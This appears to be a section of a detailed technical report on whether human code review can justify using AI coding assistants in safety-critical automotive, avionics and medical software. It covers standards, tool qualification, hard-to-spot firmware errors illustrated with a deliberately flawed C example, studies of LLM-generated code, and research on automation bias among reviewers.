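|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
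| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team must qualify the tool by gathering evidence that it is fit for its intended use. The standard lists four methods: a record of past use, an evaluation of the vendor's development process, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool in ASIL D work, the last two are the most strongly recommended. NVIDIA follows this procedure for its Ada tools, which their supplier, AdaCore, qualified at TCL2 and TCL3 for ASIL D work.

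### The circularity in the coding assistant's rating

A firm might apply these steps to an assistant that writes ASIL D functions. The assistant can introduce an error, so its impact is TI2. The firm then argues that a qualified engineer reviews every change and will very probably catch such an error, which gives TD1. Together, TI2 and TD1 give TCL1, so the assistant needs no qualification. Its use then looks justified in the safety case, because the standard's own procedure has produced the lowest level of concern.

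The result depends on the word "high" in TD1. The standard sets no number for it and does not require the team to measure how many of the assistant's errors its reviewers catch. A firm can therefore choose TD1 because it has a review, without knowing how good the review is. If the firm then defends the review by saying that the assistant is a TCL1 tool and so a minor concern, the argument is circular, because that rating depends on the review. Without that defense, the argument is still unsupported.

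The premise cannot be defended by assuming that the assistant makes no errors. Zinovyeva and colleagues asked nine developers in the AUMOVIO pilot how often the generated code conformed to the rules. One answered "always", five "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never".

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a statistical rule of thumb for how much evidence a firm would need to support a claim about its reviewers' miss rate. If reviewers face *n* independent errors and catch them all, the firm can be 95% confident that their true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. A reviewer who misses 1% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. To claim a miss rate below 1%, a firm would therefore need its reviewers to catch all of around 300 known errors. If they caught all of 30, the firm could only claim a miss rate below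 about 10%.

Even this holds only for errors like those in the trial. Tan notes that such guarantees apply to one fixed configuration of the generator, so a new version of the model could require a new trial.

The industry relied on reviews of human-written code before language models existed, without measuring how many mistakes those reviews caught. One argument for the usual practice is that the industry accepts human-written code after the inspection and testing in ISO 26262, so AI-generated code that passes the same checks should be no worse off. This is a fair point about consistency, but trust in reviews of human-written code is based on decades of products and recalls. That record can't simply carry over to AI, which may make different mistakes and can produce much more code for the same reviewers.

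A better reply is that TD1 rests on static analysis, unit tests and runs on the controller as well as on the reviewer, and these also catch the assistant's errors. The rating is meant to work this way under the standard, and for many errors the reply is convincing. For example, a test drive will expose a function that rejects all speeds above 1500. The reply is weak for errors that every check tends to miss, such as the frozen-sensor error, and weaker still if the same assistant wrote the tests.

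A cautious firm could instead accept TD3 and qualify the assistant. That would be honest, but it seems hard to do. Vendors did not develop the large commercial models under an automotive safety standard. A record of past use is weak evidence once the vendor has replaced the model, and validation by testing is difficult because the tool can answer the same request differently each time. This difficulty probably makes firms more inclined to claim TD1 than they should be.

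The most promising solution is to limit the assistant to code for which there is a reason to expect high detection. A firm could let it write only units with formal specifications and have a qualified tool prove that each unit meets its specification. Detection would then rest on the proof, at least for everything in the specification. Tan tried a related approach on the structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar, where an AI-generated design program had to pass 23 fixed checks before anyone could use it. The program passed them all at the first attempt. Later in the same work, some of the calculated stresses looked favourable, but Tan didn't count them as passes because there wasn't enough evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer. Those results went to an engineer for judgement.

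Tan distinguishes the soundness of a check from the faithfulness of the specification behind it. A proof can be correct even if the specification is wrong, so someone has to compare the specification with what the vehicle needs. That person's detection rate is also unmeasured, although they have much less to read than in a full code review.

### MISRA's position on AI-generated code

MISRA reportedly holds that AI-generated code should be treated exactly like hand-written code, which would settle part of the question. The evidence comes mainly from Parasoft, which sells code-checking tools and takes part in MISRA's working groups. *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* (DEVOPSdigest, 2025) reports that the 2025 guidelines clarify that "AI-generated code should be treated the same as handwritten code". *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges* (Rozenau,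 2025) gives the same account. Rozenau works at Parasoft and belongs to the MISRA working group.

MISRA's free documents do not confirm the vendor's claim about AI. MISRA's *Frequently asked questions* names MISRA C:2025 as the current version and does not mention AI. In January 2025, MISRA published an introduction to automatic code generation (MISRA, 2025), but it covers an older technique, in which a tool translates an engineer's diagram of a control system into source code. It states that "similar criteria can be applied" to such code as to manual code, and does not mention language models. The claim is plausible and comes from someone in a position to know, but it is still a vendor's report of MISRA's view.

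MISRA relaxes some rules for code translated from diagrams. In Flaherty's *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of Perforce describes this as code that no human ever reads or modifies. A rule against names that differ only by a letter l and a digit 1 is pointless there. The rule does matter for AI-generated code, at least where human review is the safeguard, because the reviewer has to read the code and can easily confuse such names.

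Rozenau's reason is that a language model lacks the determinism of a diagram translator. Another difference is that a diagram can run as a simulation, so a team can run the same test cases on the diagram and the generated code and compare the results. MISRA lists this back-to-back test among the ISO 26262 requirements that make diagram translation robust. A team can't do this test when a language model works from a written requirement, because the requirement can't be run.

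Rozenau adds that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory for AI-generated code. ISO 26262 is less strict, as the lettered methods show. Applying the MISRA rules in full is still sensible, because models often break them without special instructions. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) found this for MISRA C++. But applying the rules only addresses conformance and does not supply the missing detection rate.

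### Aircraft, machinery and medical devices

For aircraft software, DO-178C sets objectives instead of grading methods. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At levels A and B, someone other than the developer must verify that the source code meets its detailed requirements, although a tool may do equivalent work. This is stricter than ISO 26262, which assigns no independence level to the person who reads the code. A development tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. An assistant whose output is fully verified can therefore be used without qualification here too. Tan notes that the rigour of any required qualification depends on the tool's possible impact and the software level.

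IEC 61508 also rates some techniques "highly recommended". A team that leaves one out must explain why and should agree the reason with its assessor. The standard's most demanding tool class, T3, covers tools whose output ends up in the running program, which would include a coding assistant. According to IEC, the third edition of Part 2 is due to add a reference to software support tools. IEC's timetable had voting on the text closing in November 2026.

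IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into three safety classes, from A, where a failure cannot injure anyone, to C, where it could cause death or serious injury. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must define how it will verify each software unit and the criteria for accepting it. For class C, those criteria must also cover topics such as fault handling, memory management and boundary conditions. The standard lets the manufacturer choose between reading the code and testing it, and has no equivalent of ISO 26262's tool confidence level (TCL) table, so medical device manufacturers have more freedom but less guidance than carmakers.

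### The third edition of ISO 26262

A new edition of ISO 26262 could address coding assistants directly, but it is not finished. Work on the software part began in October 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project record from the German standards body. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers confidence in software tools, so voting should run until early January 2027.

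UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027, while Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) forecast it for the second quarter of 2028, after a draft ballot in late 2027. The ballot on Part 8 began about a year earlier than Omnex predicted. This may bring publication forward, though the software part had drawn about 300 comments, more than any other part.

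The draft of Part 8 exempts systems already in development when the new edition appears. Much of the code that AI assistants are writing for cars today will therefore remain under the 2018 edition, which does not quantify "high" confidence.

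## Errors that reading the code does not reveal

The argument for relying on human review depends on the reviewer being able to see the error in the material they receive, which is usually the changed lines and a little surrounding code. An experienced programmer may notice within seconds that a loop runs past the end of its array, but cannot tell from those lines that the compiled program needs more memory than the chip has.

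| What the reviewer needs | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| The line itself | A loop runs one step past the end of an array |
| Another file | A caller ignores the error code that a function returns |
| The datasheet of a chip or sensor | The code sets the wrong bit in a control register |
| The requirement | The function rejects 6000, which the requirement allows |
| A measurement, or an analysis of the compiled program | A task misses its deadline, or the stack overflows |

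A firm can give the reviewer the other file, the datasheet and the requirement, but it can provide the information needed to detect a missed deadline only if someone has already measured how long the task takes.

### A torque limit that looks right

Suppose a small electric vehicle has a motor controller with an 8-bit processor. Every ten milliseconds the battery controller sends a limit on torque, the motor's turning force, because a motor that draws too much power could overheat the battery. A model writes this function, invented here for illustration:

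```c
#define MAX_STEPS     (600U)    /* highest limit the battery may send */
#define MNM_PER_STEP  (100UL)   /* one step = 0.1 Nm */

/* REQ_TRQ_014: torque shall not exceed the battery's limit. */
uint32_t LimitTorque(uint32_t request_mNm)
{
    uint32_t result_mNm = 0U;              /* no torque by default */
    const uint16_t steps = g_limitSteps;   /* one consistent copy */

    if (steps <= MAX_STEPS)
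    {
        const uint32_t limit_mNm = (uint32_t)steps * MNM_PER_STEP;
        result_mNm = (request_mNm < limit_mNm) ? request_mNm : limit_mNm;
    }
    return result_mNm;
}
```

The variable `g_limitSteps` holds the latest limit as a number of steps. The function copies it, checks that it is plausible, converts it to thousandths of a newton-metre and returns the smaller of the request and the limit. If the limit is implausible, the motor gets no torque.

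The function contains two errors, although a reviewer would like much of it. Its names include units, a comment cites the requirement, and it has a single exit and a safe default. It also follows the MISRA C rules that a tool would normally check inside a single function.

One error is in the scaling. The battery maker's message specification sets a step at 0.05 newton-metres, but the code assumes 0.1. When the battery permits 10 newton-metres, it sends the number 200, and the function allows 20 newton-metres. The constant matches its comment, so a reviewer sees no inconsistency in the code. The correct step size is in the specification, which another company may have written. A unit test will pass if the tester calculates the expected result from the same constant, and a simulator run will pass if the simulator's builder used that constant too.

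The other error concerns shared data. Each message triggers an interrupt, and a routine in another file then stores the new limit in `g_limitSteps`. The limit is a 16-bit number, which an 8-bit processor has to read one byte at a time. Suppose the limit rises from 255 to 256 while the function is copying it:

1. The function reads the low byte of the old limit, which is 255.
2. The interrupt arrives, and its routine stores 256 as a high byte of 1 and a low byte of 0.
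3. The function reads the high byte, which is now 1.
4. The combined value is 1 × 256 + 255 = 511.

The function now works with about twice the correct limit, and the plausibility check accepts 511 because it is below 600. Programmers call this kind of error a torn read. The comment "one consistent copy" is false on this processor, though it would be true on a typical 32-bit one, which reads a 16-bit number in one step. The usual fix is to block interrupts during the copy.

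To catch the torn read, a reviewer has to know that an interrupt writes the variable and that the processor handles eight bits at a time. Neither fact is in the changed lines. A specialist who has worked on the project for years probably knows both, but a colleague from another team may not think to ask.

Testing could easily miss it as well. Assume the function runs 200 times a second, the gap between the two byte reads lasts 0.125 microseconds, and messages arrive 100 times a second at unrelated moments. An interrupt falls into the gap about once every 400 seconds. If one message in 1,000 raises the limit across a multiple of 256, a torn read happens about once in 111 hours of driving. A two-hour test would almost certainly pass, but 10,000 vehicles that each run for an hour a day would produce about 90 torn reads daily. Most would do no harm, because the wrong limit lasts only until the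 function runs again five milliseconds later. The same mistake in a stored position or a shutdown threshold could be much more serious.

### Errors that appear when the firmware runs

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) measured how often AI-generated firmware compiles but then misbehaves. It tested eight models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 598 tasks using emulated boards with sensors, displays, buttons and radios. A hidden test checked what the emulated hardware did. When the models received only compiler messages as feedback, their code compiled in 99.7% of runs, but 19.9% of the programs that compiled failed the hidden test. That failure rate ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39.0% for the worst.

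In one of their examples, a program had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light every second and report both readings. The agent set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered its ultraviolet mode. The program compiled, ran and printed an ultraviolet reading of zero, as it would with a working sensor indoors. The agent found the mistake only when it could set the emulated ultraviolet light to 1500 and still saw zero. In the source code, the error is one wrong constant in an ordinary-looking line. To catch it, a reviewer would need to check that constant against the sensor's datasheet, which could take a minute with the right page open.

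Letting the agents run their programs and read the printed output raised the overall pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points, because the agents broke nearly as many working programs as they repaired. When they could also change the inputs and inspect the hardware's state, the pass rate reached 89.1%. The difference was greatest for analog inputs such as knobs. Among the analog tasks that had failed with compiler feedback alone, 29% passed once the agents could read the output, and 83% passed once they could vary the input.

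The study shows that errors of this sort are common in code that compiles, and that stronger models and better tools remove many of them. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 98.2% of the tasks when it could interact with the emulated hardware. A reviewer would then face fewer errors, though the remaining ones would tend to be those that the emulation had also failed to reveal. The study doesn't give a miss rate for human reviewers, since nobody reviewed the programs. It also used the kind of boards that hobbyists and students use, and none of the tasks came from a certified product.

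Even short code may not show what it is required to do. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) warn that a controller may look reasonable in a code review and still fail when it has to handle late sensor readings or timeouts. They gave seven models five control tasks on an emulated chip connected to a simulated machine. In the easiest task, a pump must start when a tank's level falls below 30 and stop when it rises above 80. Between those levels the pump must stay on or off as it was, and it must stop if the readings are malformed or stop arriving.

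An agent can write tests for the two thresholds, see them pass and submit a program that wrongly switches the pump off at a level of 50, which lies between them. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe this as a typical gap in agents' own tests. A reviewer who has read the requirement should catch the error, because the requirement states the rule for the middle range, but one who sees only the code may take "off unless the level is low" for a sensible design.

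The strongest model tested, GPT-5.4, passed 14 of 15 runs in the main condition, where agents had to check their own work and received no details from the hidden tests. It failed once, on the hardest task, a timed filtering sequence that had to recover from disturbances. GPT-5.4-mini passed 8 of 15. With so few runs, small differences between models mean little, but no other model passed the hardest task in that condition.

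### Deadlines, stack depth and memory transfers

Some errors can't be found in any document that a firm could give the reviewer. The time a function takes depends on the compiler's settings, the speed of the memory and the interrupts that arrive while it runs. *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching* (2025) reports that one project found missed deadlines in firmware written by language models because the program logged them while running. A reviewer might suspect that a loop is too slow, but would need a measurement or a timing analysis to know.

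Reading a function also does not reveal whether the program can overflow its stack. Each function call uses some of the stack for temporary data, and interrupts use more. The stack must hold the deepest chain of calls that can occur, plus any interrupts that can arrive at that moment. Suppose a controller has 1,024 bytes of stack. Its deepest chain uses 620 bytes and two nested interrupts use 140 each, for a total of 900. A model then adds a 160-byte text buffer to the last function in that chain. The total is now 1,060 bytes, so the program can write 36 bytes past the end of the stack. The reviewer sees a small array in a correct function. The overflow happens only if both interrupts arrive while the program is at its deepest point, which may never occur in testing.

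Tools can calculate stack depth from the compiled program if they can identify every possible call. Calls through pointers make this difficult, because the source line doesn't name the function that will run. Recursion, which MISRA C bars, makes it even harder.

Another kind of conflict can come from the direct memory access (DMA) controller, which many chips use to copy data between memory and a device while the processor does something else. Every line of a function that processes a buffer of sensor samples may be correct, but the DMA controller may be replacing the second half of the buffer with newer samples while the function runs. On chips with a cache, a small fast store of recently used data, the processor may also keep reading old samples after new ones have reached main memory. The settings that determine whether this happens are often in a start-up file that the change doesn't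 touch. A reviewer who knows the hardware can ask how the buffer is protected, but nothing in the function shows that anything else is using the buffer.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

The best-known dispute about such errors predates AI-generated code. Starting in 2009, Toyota recalled millions of vehicles after reports of unintended acceleration. The company blamed sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the accelerator, while some owners blamed the electronic throttle. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to look for an electronic cause.

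NASA's engineers analyzed the throttle software with several tools, modelled parts of it and tested hardware and vehicles. In their report, published in February 2011, they identified no electronic fault that would explain the reports of large, uncontrolled throttle openings. They found that tiny metal growths called tin whiskers could cause short circuits in one type of pedal sensor. They also cautioned that not finding a cause did not prove that none existed, because the system was too complex for such a proof.

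The plaintiffs' experts later studied the source code for much longer. In October 2013 one of them, embedded software engineer Michael Barr, testified in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a 2007 crash in which a passenger in a 2005 Camry died. Barr told the jury that the software could use 94% of its stack, while Toyota had calculated 41%. He said Toyota's calculation had missed some calls made through pointers and some library code. Even the 94% figure did not include recursive functions.

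Barr said that data the operating system used to manage its tasks lay next to the stack, so a stack overflow could corrupt this data and stop a task. Barr focused on one task, which the court called "Task X" to protect Toyota's trade secrets. Task X calculated the throttle angle and ran several of the fail-safes. If it stopped while the throttle was open, the throttle could stay open, and Barr said the watchdog timer would not reliably detect this. Barr also argued that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop the task without a stack overflow.

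The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. The cause of the crash remains contested. Barr testified that the software could fail in this way, but nobody recovered a record of a stack overflow or a dead task from the Camry, and such a failure may leave no trace once the power is off. A stack that is 94% full has not overflowed, so the overflow argument depends on how much the recursion could add. Toyota has maintained that its electronics were not to blame, and NHTSA concluded that drivers pressing the wrong pedal had probably caused many of the incidents.

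The disagreement over 41% and 94% matters more for code review than the verdict does. Both figures describe the same kind of quantity in the same software, and a reviewer could not have chosen between them by reading one function. Someone had to trace the calls through the whole program and notice which ones the first calculation had omitted.

### Errors found in AI-generated automotive code

Researchers have studied AI-generated code extensively, but very little of that work concerns firmware. The revised version of *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) covers 126 studies up to June 2026. Of these, 106 reported functional bugs, where a program does something other than what its user asked for. Only 37 reported system bugs, a group that includes faults in handling memory and hardware, and hardware faults appeared in only one or two studies. Python made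 up 48% of the languages studied and C only 4%. These counts reflect what researchers looked for and recorded, so a firm can't use them to estimate how often an AI-generated C function will be wrong.

A University of Waterloo thesis, *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*, examined AI-generated C for embedded networking and found that models do poorly on tasks that work directly with memory. It also found that existing tests of C programming are too unlike real work to show this. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports a small trial in which models wrote modules that engineers had already written by hand. For one module, verification tools could prove that the human version met its specification, but not that the generated versions did. A failed proof doesn't establish that the code is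 wrong, but it leaves the question open for the reviewer.

In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) studied a mistake that is particularly difficult for a reviewer. They asked ten models for a program that turns off the windshield wipers when the hood is open. The program had to use a standard catalogue of vehicle signals, in which every value or command has a long name. Three of the models were hosted, GPT-4o (2024), GPT-4.1 (2025) and Codex (2021), and the other seven were small models that ran locally.

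Given a one-line request, the three hosted models invented signals that don't exist. This error is easy to catch because the program fails as soon as it tries to use one. When Pavel and colleagues then supplied a list of about 20 real signals, the models stopped inventing names, but all three chose `Wiping.System.Mode` when the task needed `Wiping.Mode`. Both signals exist, and both sound like the way to control a wiper, so a reviewer who has not looked them up has no reason to prefer one over the other.

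No model succeeded unless it also received a partly written program. With it, GPT-4.1 succeeded after one round of corrections and GPT-4o after two. Codex never succeeded, and in its last attempts the wipers stayed on with the hood open. None of the local models produced sensible code.

This was a single task in Python, and the models are now old, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often a current assistant would fail when writing C. The change in the type of error is more useful, because extra context replaced an error that any run would expose with one that looks plausible to a reader. A carmaker's own signal list may contain thousands of similar names that no public model has seen, and a reviewer needs that list to check whether the code uses the right one.

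### Fewer rule violations, broken code

*LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) points out that static analysis tools do not establish whether code meets its specification, so they can't catch these errors either. Such a tool would accept either 50 or 100 in the torque function.

Two small comparisons show how much rule conformance and correctness can differ. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* tested five free web assistants available in the first half of 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each had to write checksum code, which detects corrupted data, in full compliance with MISRA C++. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and each contained between 13 and 67 violations of the 2008 rules.

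DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but was the only one that did not compile. Of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program, 16 came from two lines of test code that would never go into a product. Ranking the programs by violations would therefore put a program that can't run at the top and penalize ChatGPT's for its test code.

Öztop (2026) tested newer models on C code in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a student report from Middle East Technical University in Ankara. In December 2025, Öztop ran two tasks three times each on six assistants, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model. One task was CRC16, a common checksum. The other was COBS, which encodes data so that it contains no zero bytes and a zero can mark the end of each message.

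All six did well on CRC16, with averages of 0.3 to 2.3 violations, although GitHub Copilot needed corrections in two of its three runs. COBS involves more work with pointers and buffers, and there the two measures came apart:

| Assistant, COBS task | Mean MISRA C violations | Runs that passed the functional test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
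| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.4 | 2 of 3 |

Claude's two failed programs added extra zeros to the output, which defeats the purpose of the encoding. A reviewer would have to trace the algorithm byte by byte to see this, while a simple test exposes it at once. ChatGPT's violations resulted partly from the extra code it wrote for a decoder that nobody had requested.

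Three runs are far too few to rank the assistants, and DeepSeek's only failure was in its test code. Öztop suggests that Claude's conformance may have weakened its logic, but the results don't establish a general trade-off between the two. The assistant with the most violations also failed a run. A larger study, *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%*, tested four models on 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs per condition. Short instructions about each model's most frequent violations cut violations by 44% to 83%. The share of programs that passed their tests changed little overall, though it fell significantly in two conditions. A team that tunes its prompts to reduce rule violations should therefore also check the test results.

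The comparison by Zinovyeva and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO is the most relevant to carmakers because it includes human code that had shipped in vehicles. They collected more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's projects and set aside 822 for the evaluation, 574 in C and 248 in C++. Each model had to write function bodies from the rules and the same inputs that developers give the assistant. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon Nova Pro, and Qwen3-32B with and without further training on AUMOVIO's code, all released by mid-2025.

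| Mean violations per function | Human production code | Best generated variant |
|---|---|---|
| C, coding patterns | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| C, architecture patterns | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| C++, coding patterns | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| C++, architecture patterns | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In C, every generated variant had fewer violations than the human code. In C++, the human code had fewer coding-pattern violations than any model's code, and the difference in architecture patterns was tiny. If fewer violations meant safer code, AUMOVIO's engineers would be worse than the models in C and better in C++.

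Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the C and C++ rules. Many C rules favour routine checks, which the models add everywhere and the engineers often leave out. The C++ rules give more weight to the company's own conventions for organizing software, which its engineers follow out of habit and a general-purpose model has rarely seen. Further training on AUMOVIO's code produced the best generated C++ results, which fits this explanation.

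The checkers also excluded every rule that requires tracing data through the program. The torque function would score well under such a system because it checks its input, defaults to zero and has one exit. Its scaling error and torn read would not affect the score.

The study's main limitation is that Zinovyeva and colleagues did not test whether the generated functions worked. They did not report how many compiled or passed unit tests, and did not check them against the requirements in the prompts. They also ran no significance tests, and other researchers cannot repeat the work because the code and rules belong to AUMOVIO. The results support using such a checker as a quick filter before review, as Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend, but do not justify a shorter review of functions that score well.

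The nine developers in the two-week pilot seem to have treated the checker in roughly this way. In a survey question about which tool they used most, the separate checking command received four of ten selections, and generating and editing code received three each. The developers ran the checking command on their own code as well as the model's. They rated the assistant 3.89 out of 5 overall, and six of the eight with a preference chose the faster, prompt-based models over the ones with further training. The developers had volunteered and all the answers are self-reported, so the pilot can show how the tools fitted into their work but not whether anyone caught more errors.

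## Automation bias in code review

A reviewer who has the requirement, the datasheet and a timing measurement may still approve a faulty function because an AI tool wrote it and the tool is usually right. Effective human review therefore also requires reviewers to judge code independently of how competent its source appears. The main threat to that independence is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants.

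### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996, drawing largely on cockpit automation. They argued that people tend to use an automated aid's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. This leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or even when other information contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students with an imperfect aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students who watched the gauges without an aid.

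Both errors could occur in a review of the electric vehicle's torque function. If an AI review tool comments on the function's variable names but not on the size of a step, a reviewer who therefore never opens the battery maker's specification makes an error of omission. The code also contains a comment describing "one consistent copy" of the limit. A reviewer who accepts this description despite knowing that the processor reads one byte at a time makes an error of commission.

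Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of the research that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions do not reliably prevent it. If this holds for code review, telling reviewers to be extra careful with AI-generated code will not be enough.

The classic experiments on automation bias compared people who had an aid, such as one that advises a pilot in the cockpit, with people who had none. Researchers can't copy that design for a coding assistant, because the assistant writes the code under review and without it there would be nothing to review. A static analysis tool is closer to a cockpit aid, and a clean report from one can cause errors of omission even when people wrote all the code.

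### Other reasons for missing the same error

Suppose a reviewer approves the torque function without noticing that a step is 0.05 newton-metres and not 0.1. There are several possible explanations:

| Explanation | How the reviewer comes to miss the error |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer would normally look up the constant, but takes the AI's value as evidence that it is right |
| Complacency | The assistant has been right for weeks, and the reviewer has stopped watching it closely |
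| Anchoring | The reviewer sees 0.1 first and judges everything else against it, whoever wrote it |
| Justified trust | The reviewer has good evidence that the assistant rarely gets such constants wrong, and spends the time on riskier code |
| Ordinary miss | The reviewer checks the constants and overlooks this one, as could happen with a colleague's code |

Complacency is hard to separate from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey treated the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. Complacency is mainly a failure to monitor that arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias can also affect a reviewer who has nothing else to do.

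Anchoring, unlike automation bias, can occur without a machine. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes its usual form in programming as over-reliance on an initial approach. Hiding the author's identity might reduce automation bias, but it would not reduce anchoring. Asking reviewers to note the expected behaviour before reading the code could help with both.

Trust in a tool can also be reasonable. If 2% of the assistant's functions contain a serious error and 6% of a new colleague's do, a reviewer with limited time will probably find more errors by spending more of it on the colleague's code. The trust becomes a bias when the reviewer extends it to kinds of code that those error rates don't cover, for example by trusting the assistant's interrupt handling because its checksum functions have been reliable.

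### A test based on attribution

A missed error is due to automation bias, rather than most of these alternatives, if the same reviewer would have caught it had the code carried a colleague's name. Researchers can't test this for a single review, because a person who has read a function once can't read it afresh. They could measure the average effect by giving reviewers the same faulty functions, attributing each at random to an AI or a person, and comparing the share of errors caught under each attribution.

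If reviewers caught 60% of the errors in code labeled as a colleague's and 50% in code labeled as AI-generated, the AI label would have lowered detection by ten percentage points. If they caught 50% under both labels, the misses would have some other cause. If they caught more under the AI label, distrust would be helping them find errors. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 390 reviews under each label to detect a gap between 60% and 50% reliably, more than most code review experiments have.

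The test can miss some automation bias. A label can't recreate the trust that reviewers build over months of working with a reliable tool. Reviewers may also trust tidy, well-commented code whoever wrote it. Catch rates would then be equal under both labels, even though an AI tool that consistently produces such code would benefit most from that trust.

The result also depends on which person the researchers choose for the comparison. For example, in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code. They randomly listed the author as a Level 1 Engineer or a Principal Engineer, and the description of the change stated either that AI had assisted with the code or that it had not. Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less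 secure when its listed author was junior. The AI statement had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or the author, or on how many comments they left.

So reviewers judge code partly by its source, although at this company they did not count AI assistance against it. Almost all the participants (97.8%) used AI to generate code. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers who had not adopted AI tools rated engineers who had used them as less competent.

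The Microsoft experiment came close to being the attribution test. It produced 1,788 reviews with random labels, and three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs. But Butler and colleagues report ratings and numbers of comments, not which bugs the reviewers found. The number of comments was similar across labels, which suggests that the engineers did not approve AI-assisted code without examining it, though a comment about a variable name counts as much as one about a bug. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers began requiring at least one. The label was a single sentence, and it is unclear how many engineers noticed it.

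### Longer looks at labelled code

Labeling code as AI-generated can change how people read it even if it doesn't change how they rate it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files, each about 77 lines long. People had written all the original code before tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out. In two of the files, a header attributed certain passages to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without.

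The eye tracker measured how long participants looked at each passage and how far their eyes jumped. Short jumps usually indicate close, line-by-line reading, and long ones indicate skimming.

Participants looked longer at labelled code, especially when it was complex. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. For a six-line passage it added about five seconds, or a third, and for very short passages it made little difference. The jumps their eyes made stayed the same length. Many participants said in interviews that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they had only taken longer.

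That conclusion may be a little too strong. A reviewer who reads a passage twice at the same pace will also look longer without making shorter jumps, and the second reading can reveal an error that the first one missed. The label may also have added time for reasons unrelated to AI, since it highlighted the passage and displayed a prompt for the participant to read and compare. The files contained planted faults, but the study did not evaluate whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether they caught more errors in the extra 15 seconds.

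The interviews are more worrying than the eye-tracking data. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, but 12 changed what they looked for when code was labelled as AI-generated. Those with more trust in AI expected its logic to be sound, so they concentrated on readability, conventions and consistency with the rest of the code. One test manager expected more logical errors from people than from AI, and reported paying little attention to the labelled code unless there was time to spare. Those with less trust concentrated on the logic. One developer thought that AI-generated code might pass the automated checks and "still be logically wrong". Khojah and colleagues do not say how many of the 12 were in each group.

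In embedded work, reviewers who shifted their attention from logic to style would repeat many checks that static analysis already does, and nobody would check whether a step should be 0.05 or 0.1.

Including the prompt in the label created another risk. Of the 14 participants who used the prompt in their review, seven checked the code against it as if it were the requirement, and two of those seven also used it as documentation. This is sensible when there is nothing better to check against, but in a regulated project the developer's prompt may misstate the real requirement. If the requirement for the engine check allows 6000 revolutions per minute and the prompt specifies speeds "below 6000", the code can match the prompt but violate the requirement.

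Reviewers may also rely more on tests. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their attention from the code to the tests when a small correction to a program appeared to come from a machine. This is reasonable only if the machine did not also write the tests.

### Switching to a patch with a human's name on it

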